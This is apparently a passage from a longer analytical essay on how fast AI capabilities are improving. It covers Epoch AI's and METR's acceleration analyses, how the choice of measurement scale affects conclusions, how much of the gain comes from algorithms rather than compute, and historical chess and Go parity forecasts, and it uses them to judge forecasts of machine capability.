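Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability scores of the best models had started rising at a different rate, and found a change in April 2024. The rate nearly doubled, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Their method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine learning programming tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results only, compared the curve's predictions with results from the following months, then added one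 more result and repeated the process. This method penalizes curves that fit past results closely but predict later ones badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth can't be determined from the data.

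On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. Models struggled with METR's judgment tasks, which is consistent with this warning, but poor performance at one date doesn't show how fast they are improving.

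The date and size of the change also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 using Epoch's own index, but a 40% acceleration in October 2024 using METR's time horizons.

Progress may have sped up again since then. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and compared the company's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own capability index (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

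It is hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses the same company's index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, while the next Opus model was only 1 point above it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could reflect one jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

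### Whether "accelerating" depends on the scale

All these comparisons assume that one unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled have no definite meaning.

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at six-month intervals. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. Measured in doublings, each gain is 1, so progress is steady. Measured by the square root of the number of doublings, the gains are 1, 0.41 and 0.32, so progress is slowing. The choice of scale affects only the measured rate of progress, not the ranking of the models or the date each mark was passed.

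Item response theory offers a partial answer, because equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on a given question by the same factor. A unit of ability therefore corresponds to a definite change in results, as an Elo point does. The scale still depends on the assumption that the logistic curve σ is the right one, and a different curve could fit the same results with different spacing between ability levels.

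Nguyen and Fithian used this approach to test METR's scale. They let the data determine how difficulty for models rises with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling of time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The gain from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40-minute one falls almost entirely within the easier range.

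The flat stretch didn't change the overall trend, because it is short and each model's ability depends on its results at every task length. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability on the scale given by the odds of success, the result was almost identical to METR's original graph after rescaling. So for tasks up to about 30 hours, doublings of the horizon are a reasonable unit of progress. Longer tasks could bring another flat or steep stretch that nobody can predict from the present tasks.

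The agreement between measures is a second answer to Lewis. An uneven scale can create a false speed-up, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index would all have to be uneven in the same place. The three measures cover similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about capability in general, because nobody has a representative set of tasks for it. The claim that progress on checkable programming tasks, measured in odds of success, sped up in 2024 is much more secure.

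### How much comes from better algorithms

Researchers can compare language models without a unit of ability, as they can with versions of Stockfish, by measuring how much less computing power a newer one needs to reach a given score. For language models, they count the computing power used in training. Computing power has a true zero, so the ratio between two amounts is meaningful.

Ho and colleagues estimate this with the equation

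C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in training, k is the gain in capability from more computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from computing power alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units.

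Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 by which the best models improved. This estimate is very uncertain. The factor for algorithmic progress is 4 when estimated from the second LLaMA generation and about 20 from the third, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

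The equation also assumes that k is the same for small and large models, and it leaves out the computing power that a model uses after training to answer questions. Reasoning models use much more of this than earlier models, so some of the gain credited to their algorithms comes from this extra computing power.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its computing power have typically been too high.

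Errors of that kind would bias an estimate like Ho and colleagues'. If outsiders think a new model used three times as much computing power as it did, the equation understates the contribution of its algorithms by 0.18 units, or more than seven months of progress at the estimated rate. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

Infobae reports that METR was confident Anthropic's recent speed-up did not come from faster growth in computing power. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. An estimate that counts only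 the final training run includes the results of those experiments in the contribution of algorithms.

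## What the rates imply for forecasts of machine capability

Suppose a machine is behind the best human but improves faster, and both keep improving at steady rates. The time until it draws level is then

years to parity = (human rating − machine rating) / (machine rate − human rate)

L. Stephen Coles made a forecast this way in *Computer Chess*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, which Grace dates to 1994. Coles fitted one straight line to the ratings of chess programs since 1950 and another to those of the best humans. The programs' line rose 40 points a year and the humans' line rose 2, and the lines crossed in 1997 at a rating of about 2820. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

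Some of that accuracy was luck. The fitted line put machines at about 2700 in 1994, but Coles rated the strongest program of the time, Deep Thought II, at only 2550 or a little more. With a starting rating of 2550, the gap is about 260 points and the formula gives the year 2001.

### The same calculation from 1980

Three years is a short time to forecast, so 1980 makes a harder test. The best programs then had a rating of about 2000, and the top human, Anatoly Karpov, was at about 2700. With Grace's rate of 50 points a year for machines and 2 for humans,

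700 / (50 − 2) = 14.6 years

which puts parity in 1994 or 1995. Grace worked out the 50 from data up to 2013, which nobody had in 1980, but the record up to then would have given a similar answer. Going from 800 in 1957 to 2000 in 1980 is 52 points a year, and parity comes in 1994. If the program of 1957 really played at 1000, the rate is 43 and parity comes in 1997.

This forecast was two or three years early if parity came with the 1997 match, and about eleven years early if it came in 2006, when an engine's rating on the Swedish list first passed every human's. The 1997 date is probably a little too early, because Levy (1997) considered Deep Blue one of the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but not clearly better than Kasparov. The 2006 date is too late, because that engine ran on an ordinary PC, while the best programs of 1980 ran on large computers.

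The rates were also inaccurate. From 1980 to 2006 the best machine rating rose by only 35 points a year, and the human record rose by 6 a year, to about 150 points above Karpov's level. Those figures give a wait of 24 years.

The date moves again if engine points are worth less than human points. Let one engine point equal u human points. The machine's rate is then 50u, and the wait is 700/(50u − 2) years:

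| Value of an engine point | Where the value comes from | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no correction | 1994–95 |
| 0.85 | Kaufman, for CCRL's slower list | 1997 |
| 0.70 | Kaufman, for the CEGT list | 2001 |
| 0.55 | Computer Chess Index, for Lichess | 2007 |

These corrections come from much later engines. Early programs played many of their games against people, so the lower rows probably overstate the delay. Still, uncertainty about the unit alone can move the date by a decade.

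### What people forecast for chess and Go

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made the best-known chess forecast in 1957 and published it the next year. They expected a computer to be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they based this on recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". One of those programs played a fair game of draughts, and several others could play chess at a basic level. Simon and Newell didn't give a rate of improvement, but to get from a rating of 800 to about 2700 in ten years, programs would have had to gain 190 rating points a year, more than four times their actual rate.

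Simon never gave up the forecast. In a letter in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. When Coles asked about the forecast in the 1960s, Simon answered that the ten years assumed more researchers would work on the problem than did. That may be true, but a forecast that depends on the amount of research can't be proved wrong unless the forecaster states that amount beforehand.

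In August 1968, David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet £500 that no program would beat him within ten years. He had just beaten the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party, and McCarthy had remarked that a program would be able to beat him by then. McCarthy took the bet, and their host, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*).

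Neither side had used a trend, though in hindsight one would have helped. A straight line through ratings of 800 in 1957 and 2000 in 1980 reaches Levy's rating of 2440 in 1988, and Dr. Dobb's reports that Levy lost to Deep Thought in 1989.

Levy later used trends in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he remembers that article as predicting a computer win in 1997. But in the forum thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), a reader of a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn reports that Levy's 1986 extrapolation, from ratings between 1967 and 1985, pointed to 1994. The 1994 figure is safer because the post was written before anyone knew the answer.

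The same thread reports a survey of 43 programmers and strong players at the 1989 computer championship. Levy, one of the respondents, predicted 2014, twenty years later than the trend line. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000. By 1993 he had moved his estimate to 2010–2020, after years of trying to teach a program when a passed pawn is strong and when it is a burden. This was hard to teach, but Deep Blue won in 1997.

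| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957, chess | impression of recent progress | by 1967 | 1997 |
| Levy, 1986, chess | rating trend | 1994 | 1997 |
| Survey of 43, 1989, chess | personal judgement | median about 2000, mean 2005 | 1997 |
| Coles, 1994, chess | rating trend | 1997 | 1997 |
| Coles, 1994, chess | planned hardware | 1994 | 1997 |
| Yamashita, 2011, Go | trend | 2015 | 2016 |
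| Levy, before 2016, Go | difficulty of the game | about 2035 | 2016 |

Coles made two forecasts in one article. The second assumed that IBM would soon finish a 1,000-processor machine that examined a billion positions a second and played at a rating of 3400. The machine that won in 1997 examined 200 million positions a second.

The trends did well, but the table overstates how well. Yamashita and Coles were forecasting only a few years ahead, when the gap was already small, while Simon and Newell were trying to forecast across four decades. The fairest comparison is between Levy's trend and the 1989 survey. The trend and the survey's median answer both missed the date of the match by three years. Measured against the 2006 crossing, the survey's mean of 2005 was one year off and the trend was twelve years off.

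In Go, trends were more clearly a better guide than expert judgment. Programs had been gaining about a stone a year, even though a player has 361 possible first moves, against 20 in chess, and experts can't explain why one position is better than another. Levy gave those two facts as his reasons for forecasting 2035, but AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone explaining them. Michael Bowling, who led the poker work, came closer than Levy. About a year before the result, he told Brundage it would take at most five years.

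### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts that extend past trends can also be too low. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The blog raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had steepened, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

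The forecast looked too low within two months. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The author raised the guess to over 100 hours. Todd's spring estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, about 40 hours, was already at the top of the original range.

The forecast used a sound method with a long track record, and its error came mostly from the choice of which past trend to extend. Doubling every seven months from late November 2025 gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every 131 days, the rate METR found for models released since 2023, gives about 41 hours.

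The author also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, without using trends, and scored them in an August post on Planned Obsolescence. The author gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of the other five. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly managed two of the ten, a long video game and the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It was arguable whether they had managed a simple story game and a publishable mathematics paper. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

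The author judges that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, based on how far past each mark the systems had gone, especially in mathematics. The number of predictions that had come true doesn't show this by itself. If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by December, or roughly three by mid-August if they arrived evenly, and the actual number was between two and four.

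### Whether human improvement is slow enough to ignore

A forecast of when a machine will overtake the best unaided human can safely ignore the human's rate of improvement. Leaving that rate out of the 1980 calculation changes the answer from 14.6 years to 14. Even if the best human gained 6 points a year, the wait would be only 16 years. In general, ignoring the human rate shortens the forecast by a fraction equal to the human rate divided by the machine's, so the error is large only when the two rates are close.

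People learn from machines, but in chess and Go this has not let them keep up. AI Impacts notes that the record human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without engines. Even so, the top players gained far less than the engines did. Go professionals improved only after machines had passed them, too late to delay parity.

The reply is much stronger when people may use the machine while they work. A programmer with an AI assistant gets better whenever the assistant does. The two rates could then be nearly equal, and the formula would give a very long wait or no answer at all. A forecast of when a machine will beat an unaided person therefore doesn't apply to a person using the same machine.

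### Whether the human range is narrow

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein. The line continues far to the right of Einstein. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein almost touching because, he argues, they have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, with at most minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

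Some people conclude that a machine which reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the width of the range matters because it affects how much time will pass between AI that is useful enough to change the economy and AI that is capable enough to be dangerous.

This conclusion also assumes that a small difference between brains means little work for the people building machines, which AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs. Each generation also acquires new harmful mutations, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to improve on the design. The fact that breaking a random part makes a machine worse doesn't show that adding a part would make it better. AI Impacts accepts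 that this weakens the arguments on both sides, because the wide variation we see between people is also little evidence of how hard the range is to cross.

Machines took four or five decades to cross the range of human skill in chess and Go. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace 2015) gives about two decades for backgammon. If a general system combines skills like these, each crossing the range at a different time, its overall performance should not cross any faster than they do.

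In the best defence of the narrow range, a reader commenting on Grace's article argues that a beginner and a champion differ mostly in training, so the distance between them at chess is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence. People may choose games for competition because practice helps so much. We can partly test this by comparing players who have all practised for a long time. The German children who started before the age of ten averaged 1705 after ten years of tournaments, almost 1,200 points below Magnus Carlsen's record. At 43 points a year, machines would need 27 years just to cross that distance. Carlsen has certainly practised far more than most of those players, so training explains some of the gap, but it would have to explain nearly all of it for the range to be narrow.

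AlphaGo is better evidence for the defence. Brundage points out that extra hardware alone took one version of the program from amateur to professional strength, which suggests that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours of training is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures only how fast one finished program learns, and researchers took about fifty years to write a program that could learn like that.

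Grace also considers whether general AI might gain more from hardware than chess engines do. Engines gain 30 to 60 rating points each time computing power doubles. To estimate the equivalent gain for people, Grace starts from a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling brain size would be an increase of about seven standard deviations. That would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, or perhaps 300 points at chess. If machines gained that much per doubling, they would need 7 doublings to gain 2,000 points instead of about 44. Grace calls each step problematic, and the weakest is the doubling of brain size, since no healthy adult has a brain seven standard deviations above the average.

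Recent systems have crossed part of the human range quickly, as OpenAI's did at the informatics olympiad. But a crossing can be quick either because the range is narrow or because the rate of improvement is high. Investment and computing power have grown enormously since the days when one or two people wrote a Go program, so the speed of recent crossings doesn't prove that the range is as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it.

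### Whether progress stops at the human level

The best human's skill at a game is not a natural stopping point for machines. Chess engines kept improving at the same pace for more than a decade after passing the human record, and Go programs also became much stronger than the best professionals.

One serious objection is that progress can stop before programs reach human ability. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, observed that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. Another researcher thought that errors in transcribing conversation were settling at 20% to 50%. These descriptions were fair at the time but turned out to be poor forecasts. By 2015 programs made fewer errors than a trained annotator in the ImageNet contest.

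The other objection is that a task can have a ceiling. Ed Felten uses chess as an example in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). A player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves, in games of 50 moves, makes none in about half the games and can expect an even result in those against a perfect opponent. Even if the player loses all the rest, the player scores at least 25%, so a perfect player can't be rated more than about 200 points higher. (The exact share is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, which lowers the limit to about 145 points.) Felten used research by Kenneth Regan to put a perfect player's rating at around 3600, and expected chess ratings to flatten within a few years.

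This was half right. The top rating on the Swedish list has since passed 3600, but its rise has slowed, probably in part because the best engines draw so many games. The engines have kept improving, as the Stockfish tests with unequal thinking time showed. The ceiling limits results in one kind of contest, and it is several hundred points above any human's rating.

A forecast of superhuman performance has to assume that the task leaves room to improve on the best human. Chess, Go and programming contests have turned out to leave plenty of room, but in a simpler game the best people might already play perfectly, and no machine could surpass them.

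### From games to general capability

Chess already had a scale for rating human players that also worked for machines, and Coles saw this as the game's great virtue for AI research. The next challenges, such as language, robotics and common sense, had no such scale. Coles thought the approaching victory at chess would mean little for them, since a fast search through millions of positions doesn't help a robot pick things up.

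Hans Moravec was more hopeful. In *ROBOT* (1998), he calculated that chess machines reached championship strength with about 3% of the processing power of a human brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply only 3% of his brain's power to chess, so he took the result as support for forecasting general machine intelligence from computing power. But nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. The agreement is very weak support because a figure of 1% or 10% for Deep Blue would have sounded just as plausible.

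Applying a rate of improvement from games to general capability assumes that other work offers machines the same conditions. A game has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and a program can play itself millions of times. A person planning a wedding gets one attempt and has to deal with vendors who don't reply and guests who change their minds. In the forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, mathematics is far ahead of schedule and logistics is only about on schedule, which fits this difference.

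These rates also have a selection problem. Grace warns that qualities which are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Planned Obsolescence gives a similar warning about its own ten tasks, which had to be easy to specify, and this favours AI. Rates from such tasks are better read as an upper estimate for work in general.

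The older objection that AI progress mainly yields narrow systems has lost much of its force. In 2016 Brundage distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from methods for building general systems, and saw progress mainly in the first. A Go program, for example, couldn't write a letter. Language models can attempt almost any task, and a generation that is better at mathematics is usually better at other things too, though by different amounts.

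Long projects may also be less of a barrier than they appear. Planned Obsolescence argues that an hour's debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but that a month's work often splits into pieces of a few days or weeks. If so, systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length by assigning the pieces to one another. The author doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. If it did work, the trend in time horizons would stop being informative somewhere around 80 hours.

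The regular shape of progress that AI Impacts found in chess is the finding from games that carries over best, but the number of points gained per year doesn't carry over. Nobody has a single scale of general capability that includes both people and machines, so forecasters can't measure the gap or the human rate that the parity formula requires. The machine rate may also rise if AI does a growing share of AI research, whereas chess engines couldn't speed up their own progress.

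### How steady progress can produce a sudden change

Even a perfectly straight rating line can have abrupt effects. Suppose a machine gains 50 points a year on the best human. The last column of this table gives its chance of winning a match of 25 games, if no game ends in a draw:

| Years from parity | Rating gap | Expected score in one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −400 | 9% | almost 0% |
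| −4 | −200 | 24% | 0.2% |
| −2 | −100 | 36% | 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 93% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 400 | 91% | almost 100% |

From four years before parity to four years after, the machine gains 400 points. Its expected score in a single game rises from 24% to 76%, by at most about 7 percentage points a year. Its chance of winning the match rises from almost nothing to near certainty, mostly in the middle four years. The winner changes abruptly even though skill changes gradually, because a long match adds up many small advantages. An employer who gives all work of a certain kind to whichever worker is better on average would see a similarly abrupt change.

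People also tend not to pay attention to machines' progress until the gap with humans is small. According to the Computer History Museum, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match against any program until 1977, nine years into the bet, because none was good enough. According to the museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 still couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human. A computer did so in 1997, and computers' ratings had been climbing at a similar pace the whole time.

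Work with many steps also has a threshold. If a job has 20 steps and fails when any one of them fails, a machine with ten-to-one odds of completing each step finishes 15% of such jobs. If the machine gains 400 points, its odds on each step rise tenfold and it finishes 82%. Grace makes a similar point about machine translation, where one more percentage point of accuracy matters much more at 90% than at 30%. At the long-run pace of chess engines, a gain of 400 points takes eight to ten years. At the roughly 680 points a year that OpenAI's systems gained at the informatics olympiad, that gain would take about seven months. However, the odds of completing a step at work may not rise as fast as the odds of outscoring a student.
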